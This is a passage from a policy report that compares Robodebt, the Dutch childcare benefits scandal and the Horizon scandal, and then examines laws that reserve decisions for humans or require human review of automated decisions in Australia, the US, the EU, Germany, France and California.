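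In January 2024, the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* caused a public outcry, and Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act that May. The Act quashed all convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences that met conditions on date, workplace and prosecutor, without examining the evidence in each case. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people too. Several senior judges and lawyers were uneasy about a parliament overturning court decisions, but without the Act, innocent people would have died with a criminal record. Scotland passed its own law shortly after the Act.

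The presumption about computers was still in place when the Act passed. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. The ministry suggested focusing on evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and excluding ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs, because prosecutors might otherwise need an expert to confirm that each phone was reliable.

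#### The public inquiry

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) began in September 2020 and gained the power to compel witnesses in June 2021. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report on 8 July 2025. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists its two subjects as the human impact of the scandal and the compensation. Some people had to pay small amounts and others went to prison.

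Williams found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and he saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*, he was satisfied that senior and some less senior employees knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for being unnecessarily adversarial about compensation.

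The UK Government published its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* on 9 October 2025. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said that over £1.2 billion had been paid to 9,100 people by then. Far more people were paid than were convicted, because thousands of subpostmasters had repaid false shortfalls without going to court. The main scheme for these subpostmasters stopped taking new applications on 31 January 2026.

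The rest of the report will deal with how the scandal happened and who was responsible. Williams had not yet published it on 8 July 2026, exactly a year after Volume 1. He explained that day, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), that he had spent most of the months after the hearings on compensation and the victims' accounts. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and described even that as very unlikely. The police are investigating possible crimes at the Post Office and are waiting for the final report before recommending charges.

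## What the three scandals show about delegating to AI

Robodebt, the Dutch benefits office and Horizon relied on very different software, but in all three cases innocent people spent years contesting errors that somebody inside the organisation already knew about.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what? | Claimants had to disprove a debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips | Parents had to prove they had paid their whole share, or lose everything | Subpostmasters had to explain a shortfall, and courts presumed the computer was right |
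| Could staff override the output? | Officials could recalculate a debt, but the software raised most debts without them | Yes, since the model only chose whom to check | Subpostmasters couldn't dispute a figure, though managers could have stopped pursuing it |
| Did warnings reach anyone with power? | Ministers, by early 2015 | Senior officials, by March 2017 | The Post Office, by July 2013 at the latest |
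| Could victims see that others were affected? | From about January 2017, through the press | Families at one agency could, but many others couldn't | Hardly at all for the first ten years |
| What corrected the error? | Two court cases | A lawyer, journalists, two members of parliament and a court that changed its mind | A lawsuit by 555 people, appeals and a television drama |

The cases are most alike in that each organisation treated its own figure or suspicion as correct until the accused person could disprove it. This also shifted the work of checking onto the accused. Before Robodebt, an Australian officer had to spend time looking into a misleading match between two sets of records. Robodebt left that work to the claimant, so the department had less reason to avoid bad matches.

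The power to override made less difference than one might expect. Dutch officials had that power but still demanded full repayment because they thought the law required it, and the highest administrative court agreed with them for years.

Better detection of errors wouldn't have been enough either. Lawyers warned the Australian government roughly five years before it stopped relying on averaging. Sandra Palmen warned her superiors 31 months before the Dutch court changed its interpretation, and Simon Clarke warned the Post Office more than six years before the Horizon judgment.

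Some people with power didn't ask about such warnings, and others didn't pass them on. The Canberra Times' *Prime Minister calls robodebt scheme a 'gross betrayal and a human tragedy'* reports the Royal Commission's finding that Scott Morrison took the proposal to cabinet without the caveat that it needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found no corrupt conduct by him. The Royal Commission also thought a later minister, Christian Porter, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had. Renee Leon, a former head of the Department of Human Services, testified that another minister, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. Robert says he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down.

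### Correction from outside

Courts, journalists, politicians and victims forced the correction in each country. Insiders had written much of the evidence, but it had little effect until outsiders obtained it.

The *Ombudsman Review*, published by Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission in November 2026, argues that ombudsmen are well placed to spot early signs of a scandal because they are independent and investigate individual complaints. The Dutch ombudsman spotted the problem in 2017 but could only recommend compensation. The Australian ombudsman reported the same year after officials had misled him, and ministers then used his report to defend Robodebt.

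The three cases can't show how often organisations correct their own mistakes, because there is no scandal when an office finds a fault in its first month and refunds everyone.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

None of these systems was modern general-purpose AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "extremely rigid" and unable to depart from its coded rules. A language model could have read a letter explaining that a job had ended in December. But its mistakes would be much harder to trace than Robodebt's, which anyone with a calculator could reproduce. The commission expected more complex AI to be capable of greater damage for this reason, and because of its speed and scale.

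The scandals are also weak evidence about systems that pass safety tests, because none of the three systems had passed a serious one. Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start. If the cabinet committee had seen the 2014 legal advice, it would have had to drop averaging or ask Parliament to change the law. A competent review could also have caught the Dutch model's use of nationality. Horizon is a harder case, because careful testing can miss a fault that appears in very few accounts. The three cases are at least as much a reason to improve approval as to doubt it.

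Each scandal also centred on one large programme, so none is an example of cumulative delegation. People were involved throughout. Officials chose many of the Dutch families by hand, a jury convicted Seema Misra, and ministers defended Robodebt in public, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from automation. In Australia, automation clearly increased the number of people the department pursued. In the Netherlands, the rule on full repayment would have ruined families whatever method the office used to find them.

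### How long a fault can last

A fault in any type of software can last for years if the decisions it causes are difficult or expensive to contest. Suppose a system sends 1,000 wrong demands a month. If 20% of recipients contest them and win, the agency has to reverse 200 decisions a month, and somebody will probably ask why. If contesting a demand takes old payslips and a lawyer, perhaps only 1% will try. The agency then reverses ten decisions a month, and its managers may take that as a sign that the system works.

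This matters more when a society automates many functions at once. Robodebt harmed so many people so quickly that newspapers were reporting on it about four months after the mass mailing began. Horizon's false shortfalls were scattered over thousands of branches and many years. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, a decade after Horizon was introduced. Hundreds of small systems that each harm two people a month would be more like Horizon, because two victims of the same system would rarely meet.

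The people who correct such faults are also a limited pool shared across systems, like the benefits agency's trained caseworkers. To use invented figures, suppose a country has enough specialist lawyers, persistent journalists and interested politicians to pursue two faulty systems at a time, and each case takes five years. It can then correct four faults in ten years. If one new fault appears every year, six of the ten will still be doing harm at the end of the decade. The country could train more lawyers, but cheap appeals would help more, because victims could then get many faults corrected without a campaign.

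### Australia after the Royal Commission

In July 2023, Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to monitor and audit them, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also said people should be told when a computer had decided their case and how to challenge the result.

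Another unlawful system was already running when the Royal Commission reported. In 2022, Parliament required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support, but two agencies failed to update their software. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, the software kept cancelling payments without considering anyone's circumstances until July 2024, a year after the Commission's report. Quality checks missed the problem for more than two years. The head of the employment department stopped the cancellations after learning of them, which shows that agencies can correct such errors themselves.

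Agencies have also been slow to disclose what they automate. The Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies that are legally allowed to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it.

#### The aged-care tool

Since November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded home care have had to go through the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it isn't modern AI either. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level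 mistake can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

According to an internal message in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates formally decide on the funding level, using a method that the rules prescribe. But neither they nor the assessors can replace the algorithm's result, even if they think it is clinically wrong.

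*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before launch. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr (2026) traced the ban on overrides to page 37 of a user guide. The rule cited there didn't mention overrides. Scarr sits on the parliamentary committee that examined the rules, and nobody had raised the ban with it. The Robodebt cabinet submission had similarly left out averaging. In both cases, the document politicians examined omitted the feature that later caused most of the trouble.

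On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. The bill would also require an explanation of how the tool was used, and let people the tool had already assessed ask for a new assessment. The House of Representatives must still approve it. A Senate committee was again calling for such a law around the year's last sitting day, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, so the bill probably can't pass before 2027.

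The government has reasons for resisting. According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, aged care minister Sam Rae points out that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. The department argues that money is limited and that a standard method distributes it more consistently. Rae also claimed that the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waiting times by about five months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated.

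A delay of that length would be serious, since about 113,000 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025. But the cost estimate is awkward for the government, because overrides could cost billions only if assessors raised many people's funding. That would mean either assessors are too generous or the tool gives many people too little.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had run the aged-care system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that he did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions, but Anderson replied that these involved earlier versions.

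The reviews don't settle the matter. Liao reports 989 requests in about seven months, against 170 in all of the previous financial year. By early June, the department had changed 132 decisions (59%) and upheld 92. But people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result. If the tool handles as many cases as the department did the year before (more than 200,000), fewer than 1% of people asked for a review. The rest may be satisfied or may not know how to object.

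Anderson wants the law to let delegates override the tool's decisions with their own. The government instead plans to let them refer exceptional cases to the head of the department, starting in January 2027. Anderson doubts that this is enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Those qualifications would matter more if the tool could be overridden. An independent review of the tool is due in the first half of 2027.

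Politicians reacted to this tool sooner than they did to Robodebt, and the Senate voted to change it within eight months. Critics could readily compare the tool to Robodebt, but that earlier scandal hadn't stopped the department from removing the override.

#### Bills and a promised framework

The National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for Australians with disabilities. A 2026 government bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the scheme, which the bill's explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that automated decisions would be harder to review. New Zealand took a narrower approach in a welfare law it passed in May. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026)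 describes the law as automating only straightforward decisions that require no discretion.

The Australian government wants to control the cost of a scheme that has 775,000 participants, up from the 410,000 it first expected. It planned to cut A$38 billion from projected spending over four years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*. The cost explains why the government wants cheaper administration and tighter eligibility, but not why a computer should exercise discretion. The government had hoped to pass the bill by the end of June, but iTnews still described it as a bill in July.

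That month, the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to make automated decisions across federal agencies fair, accurate and transparent. Public consultation had ended in January 2025, and by November 2026 the government still hadn't given a date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain their basis and guarantee a right to review. The House was still considering it in early November.

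On 5 November, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, published *Computer Says No*, which has the same title as the 2021 study of automation bias. The report warns that the government risks repeating Robodebt. It also goes further than the Ombudsman's findings by claiming that the aged-care tool often underestimates people's needs. Its eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body with power to investigate them. More than three years earlier, the Royal Commission had asked for a body to monitor and audit such systems.

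## Limits on automating governmental and critical functions

A reserved function is one that law or policy keeps for human beings, however well a machine performs it. Germany's general law on administrative procedure forbids agencies to leave discretionary decisions entirely to machines, and American policy leaves the launch of nuclear weapons to people. Australia's disability insurance bill, by contrast, would let a computer make discretionary decisions.

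Laws that reserve some functions for people could limit cumulative delegation, because that work stays with people no matter how many AI systems pass their safety tests. Whether they do depends on which part of the work a law reserves, and why.

### Three grounds for reserving a function

The most obvious reason for limits is that mistakes could do great harm. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws on American administrative law, suggests that people should set critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI, or closely direct any AI that does so, because lives depend on them. But this argument depends on whether people or machines make worse mistakes, and high stakes become a reason to automate a task once a machine is better at it. For example, airliners usually land automatically in very thick fog because an autopilot does it more reliably than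 a pilot who can't see the runway.

Another reason to limit automation is that somebody has to answer to the public for a decision. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, use the term "non-delegable core" for the decisions that need such a person: those that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. They want a person to take part in making each of these decisions, rather than only review it afterwards. They grant that good software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge, but argue that software can't bear responsibility, however good it becomes.

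Engin and colleagues argue that rule-writers can't foresee these cases. This is their answer to the objection that the people who wrote the software's rules are responsible for what it decides. Their argument is convincing for a decision to take a child into care, but much less so for a pension determined by a date of birth and a contribution record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises the related concern that a constitution giving powers to human office-holders may not allow them to pass core functions to systems that no official can meaningfully oversee.

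A legislature may also reserve work for people so that they don't lose the ability to do it. This purpose doesn't require people to make every decision, or even the most important ones. They only have to do enough of the work to stay good at it and teach others.

The three grounds draw the line in different places:

| | Stakes of error | Answering to the public | Keeping the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
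| Launching a nuclear weapon | Reserve it | Reserve it | Adds little |
| Landing an airliner in fog | Automate it if the autopilot is safer | Adds little | Have pilots practise landing by hand |
| Setting the national level of housing benefit | Weak case, since parliament can correct it next year | Reserve it | Adds little |
| Working out one woman's housing benefit | Depends on who makes fewer mistakes | Reserve it only where the law leaves a choice | Have staff work out some cases by hand |

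A law that limits automation based only on stakes or public responsibility could let an agency automate all its routine calculations, and nobody would learn how to do them.

### Work that American contractors may not do

The United States has a long official list of functions reserved for federal employees, but it wrote the list to control contractors. A 1998 law defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. In 2011, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets the rules for federal purchasing, issued Policy Letter 11-01 to explain how to apply this definition.

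The letter reserves any function that meets either of two tests. The first is met if the function exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, as arresting someone or sentencing a criminal to prison does. The second is met if the function involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others are possible. A contractor may still exercise discretion if existing guidance limits the range of acceptable decisions and officials can oversee and override the contractor's decisions.

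The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) bars contractors from functions such as commanding troops, controlling prosecutions, setting agency policy, choosing federal employees and awarding contracts. It generally allows them to help develop regulations, evaluate bids and give officials legal advice. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy makes the same distinction within individual jobs. A contractor may draft a regulation or screen applicants' résumés, but only a federal employee may decide what the regulation contains or interview and select the applicants.

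The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) bars contractors from doing work "so close to a final agency product" that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. To prevent this, an agency needs enough trained employees to evaluate the work independently, and it must consider whether they have time to do so.

The letter also defines a "critical function" as one an agency needs to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may do such work, but the agency must keep enough skilled employees to manage them and to continue the work if a contractor fails. OFPP refused to publish a list of critical functions because these functions differ between agencies and change over time.

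It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The regulation prohibits using contracts for inherently governmental work, so it doesn't directly cover software that an agency builds and runs itself. If an agency buys a model that refuses benefit claims, one could argue either that the purchase is a contract for inherently governmental work or that the agency has bought a tool and still does the work itself. National Law Review notes that neither the regulation nor most agencies' additions to it impose a blanket ban on contractors using AI. Congress has restricted particular suppliers, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in defence contracts.

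Even if a court declared a function inherently governmental on constitutional grounds, the executive might still be able to contract it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function”* (2014).

The doctrine has so far survived a large rewrite of the purchasing rules. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, Koses (2025) told staff at the General Services Administration to use a shorter version of the rules from November 2025. That version keeps both Policy Letter 11-01 and the section on inherently governmental functions, with plainer wording. The government has begun the formal process of making it permanent, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026).

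### Discretion in Germany and self-learning algorithms in France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An agency has discretion when the law provides that it "may" do something. It has a margin of judgement when it must apply a vague standard, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, and courts largely accept its assessment.

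The ban in Section 35a does not cover all administrative decisions. Tax and social benefits have their own provisions, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and neither expressly excludes discretionary decisions. The woman with the disputed housing benefit would come under the social benefits provision. Section 35a also stops applying once an official takes part in the decision.

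Legislators can also make a decision automatable by removing discretion from it. The Dutch did something similar when a new law on traffic fines made no allowance for a missing road sign. A ban meant to protect human judgement may therefore encourage lawmakers to write rules that leave no room for it.

In France, the limits on automation depend first on how well the agency understands its algorithm. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm was used and to let them appeal to a human. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) calls the act arguably the international gold standard. In 2018, parliament passed a law extending the power to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council.

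The Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018 but set limits. An agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it can't disclose how the algorithm works, for instance because of an official secret, or if the algorithm processes sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The agency must also understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

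This still allows machine learning, because a developer can train a model, freeze it so that it no longer revises its own rules, and give it to an agency to check. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle for a large language model, because even its developer usually can't trace exactly why it produced a particular answer. An agency would also have trouble showing that it controlled a model if the supplier updated the model without telling the agency. But these conditions apply only where the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an agency can avoid them by having an official adopt the result.

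### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was political and included no inspections or penalties. The next month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The provision, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, creates no offence.

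The Lima statement covered the decision to launch, but a president would make that decision within minutes, using information that other people or machines had prepared. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an American programme to connect military command systems, in which AI helps organise and analyse incoming information. One of its aims is to include nuclear command and control.

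A false alarm shows why the preparation for a decision matters. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and reported it as false. He had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that reserved only the launch decision for humans would have allowed the Soviet Union to automate his job.

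In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. That would cover an officer like Petrov, but it was one administration's policy.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in other American weapons. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt from the reviews.

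The directive covers weapons more closely than the software that finds their targets. The targeting system Maven doesn't need this approval as long as people select the targets for attack. The paper on arms control cites a stricter proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement.

Since the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, which leaves suppliers less room to impose their own limits.

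### Duties to keep a fallback

Critical infrastructure has few reserved functions. Regulators usually let operators automate the work and require them to prepare for the day the automation fails.

Aviation comes closest to protecting a skill for its own sake. In 2009, an Air France jet over the Atlantic lost its airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. American airline pilots must now practise flying by hand in a simulator, including at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings. On ordinary flights, practice is mostly up to the airline. The Federal Aviation Administration warned in 2013 that manual handling errors were increasing. Government inspectors reported in 2016 that the agency lacked a sufficient process for assessing manual flying skills. In 2022, the agency advised airlines to give pilots regular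 chances to fly by hand, but the advice isn't binding.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, places stricter duties of a different kind on financial firms. A bank or insurer that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical function must document, test and regularly review an exit plan. The plan must explain how the firm would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. In November 2025, European regulators named the first 19 suppliers they consider critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

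Such a plan lets a bank leave a supplier, but the bank may still depend on automation. A bank complies if it replaces one company's model with another's, even if no employee could assess a loan by hand. Many banks that use one supplier may also name the same alternative, so they would all rely on the same backup. American agencies have a similar gap because OFPP accepts "another contractor" as a fallback for a critical function.

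In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. The power companies restored service within hours by sending crews to substations to operate the equipment by hand. They could do this because they still had the crews and the manual switches.

North American grid operators must train control-room staff every year to restart the network after a blackout. They must also test each year that they can run the network for at least two hours without the main control centre. But the backup is usually another computerised control centre, so the test doesn't show whether people could manage without computers. A restart also takes time, even with trained staff. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators rebuilt the network from hydroelectric plants and connections to neighbouring countries, which took about 16 hours in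 Spain.

### The judge who signs what software drafts

Suppose the law allows only a judge to order an eviction. A judge hears 12 cases a day and spends 40 minutes on each. The court then buys software that reads the file, summarises the tenant's defence and drafts an order with reasons. The judge now signs 60 orders a day, spending eight minutes on each. The court is still obeying the law, because she signs every order and can reject any draft. The tenant can also appeal.

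The court could measure how much the judge still decides by giving her some randomly chosen files without the software's draft. In an invented example, she gives the tenant more time to leave in 30% of the cases without a draft but in only 14% of the cases with one, and the software recommends more time in 12%. The drafts have then changed the result for at least 16 tenants in every 100. This would show that much of the decision has moved to the drafting, a step the law didn't mention, though not whether the judge or the software applies the law better.

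A German-style ban on fully automated decisions wouldn't help, because the judge signs every order. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's standard for contractors would fit better, since the draft is close to a final product and eight minutes may be too short for the judge to evaluate it independently. Engin and colleagues would probably object too, since they don't want human authority to be a formality.

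American judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. A clerk typically works for one judge, so a clerk's mistaken view of the law affects that judge's cases, but the same mistake in an AI program could affect every court in the country if they all used it for drafting. Drafting is also how many young lawyers learn to reason like judges. If software does it, courts may later have trouble finding anyone who can tell that a draft is wrong.

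*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to review National Endowment for the Humanities grants in 2025. They pasted in grant descriptions and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. The government based its decision to end more than 1,400 grants on the chatbot's answers.

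Formally, people made these decisions. The government argued in court that ChatGPT had only provided context. In May 2026, the court rejected this argument, treated the classifications as the government's own, and found the cancellations unconstitutional. Officials therefore remained answerable for classifications ChatGPT had made. But holding them answerable took a lawsuit, and the written prompts were unusually clear evidence of what the staff had wanted.

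Lawmakers can reserve preparatory steps too. The American list of reserved functions includes drafting testimony to Congress and replying to auditors, which only federal employees may do. But reserving every step that might influence a decision would cover most office work, and small steps are easy to overlook. For example, under the 2025 memo that preserved the list, staff with questions about the new rules were to try the agency's chatbot first.

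Limits on a few named functions are therefore unlikely to limit how much is delegated to AI systems overall. An agency can automate the preparatory work for a restricted decision, and a legislature can remove the discretion that triggered the ban. Neither has to limit the functions that aren't on the list.

### Pressure to evade the limits

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI, such as restricting its autonomy in some fields and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect these to be "mostly" stopgaps. Limits give up some of the value AI could provide, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A country that adopts such limits could also fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues still think stopgaps could be important while people look for something better.

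Governments are likely to face pressure to delegate more of their work to AI. AI could make administration cheaper and improve a state's position against its rivals. It also appeals to rulers who want control, because software that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. Even where politicians formally keep a decision, they may depend on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

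The pressure to automate a step reserved for a person can grow as the work around it gets faster. Suppose a decision takes ten days, nine for preparation and one for an official to decide. Making the official's step 100 times faster would cut the total by only about 10%. But if software first makes the preparation 100 times faster, the total falls to 1.09 days, and the official's step accounts for 92% of it. Automating her step for the same speedup would then make the whole process about 11 times faster.

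*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to companies that use AI to develop AI. People there still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, predict that competition will push companies to hand these decisions to AI too.

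However, the official adds one day whether or not the preparation is automated. That day may matter a great deal in a race to develop AI, because each result is the starting point for the next. But someone who used to wait ten days for a building permit may not care whether it now takes one day or two hours.

Competition is a stronger objection to limits on companies and armies than to limits on courts or benefits offices. A benefits agency has no foreign rival that can take its claimants, so another country's decision to automate doesn't force it to follow. Its budget and backlog may still be enough to make managers look for a way around a limit.

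International limits also need a way to check that other states comply. The paper on arms control describes how inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring its neutron radiation. No comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector could watch an officer press a button without learning whether the officer had made the decision. Limits on automating nuclear launch may survive without verification, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the power to launch, and no state benefits from an accidental war.

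### What limits cost

Reserving work for people can also hurt the public. A rule that slowed Australia's aged-care assessments, for example, would make many people who are already waiting go longer without help. Officials make mistakes and have prejudices too, as some who awarded Dutch student grants did. Engin and colleagues, who want a non-delegable core, agree that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly serve people better.

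In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of New York bail decisions to simulate an algorithm making them instead. In the simulation, the algorithm could have reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. In the randomised trial of advice to a judge, however, replacing the judge with a risk score would have made decisions less accurate. How much is lost by reserving bail decisions for judges therefore depends on the court and the algorithm, and in some places it may be nothing.

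Defenders of reserved functions can reply that a short list requires few staff. Suppose a government makes 10 million decisions a year and reserves 20,000 of the most serious for humans, such as taking children into care. At five hours each, these would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 full-time employees. Reserving all 10 million at half an hour each would take 2,500 employees.

The short list sacrifices little of the benefit of automation because it leaves 99.8% of the decisions open to it. The government could also require staff to work out 1% of the routine cases by hand, which would take about 25 more people. Those 25 couldn't replace 2,500 caseworkers in an emergency, but they could train others to do the work.

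## Laws that require a human decision

A human-decision mandate is a rule that requires a person to make, confirm or be able to reverse a given kind of decision. It doesn't reserve a whole function for people, so a benefits agency can automate nearly all its work and still comply, as long as a person has the required role in those decisions.

Laws differ in the part they require a person to play. For the woman on housing benefit, a law could require an official to decide whether she owes 960 euros. It could let software decide, but require an official to confirm the result before the letter goes out. It could let the letter go out at once and give her a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Or it could require only that somebody be able to stop the software.

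### A person must decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. Germany's rules on automated benefit decisions rely on the last exception.

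Because of the word "solely", a company can defend itself by pointing to a person who made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision.

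The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed her an explanation, since the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA claimed to have made no decision. But the court didn't specify how strong the influence must be, so a lender that treats the score as one factor among several may still fall outside Article 22.

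In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### A person must confirm

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, applies to discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

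Suppose a warehouse's software scores packers from 0 to 100 and recommends dismissing anyone below 40. If dismissal notices go out automatically, the employer relies solely on the software and breaks the law. If a manager dismisses a packer mainly because she scored 35, the employer relies primarily on the software, and someone has to corroborate the decision. If the manager dismisses her mainly because of three earlier complaints, the employer has no duty to corroborate the decision or tell her about the software, even if the manager would not have dismissed her without the low score.

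The last two cases can look identical from outside, and National Law Review notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies". But once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the act puts the burden on the employer to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a strength of the act, because the employer has the records.

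The reviewer may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it, which makes the requirement less demanding than it sounds. If a faulty scanner made the packer look slow, a manager could check her score against the scanner's records and find that they match. An earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis.

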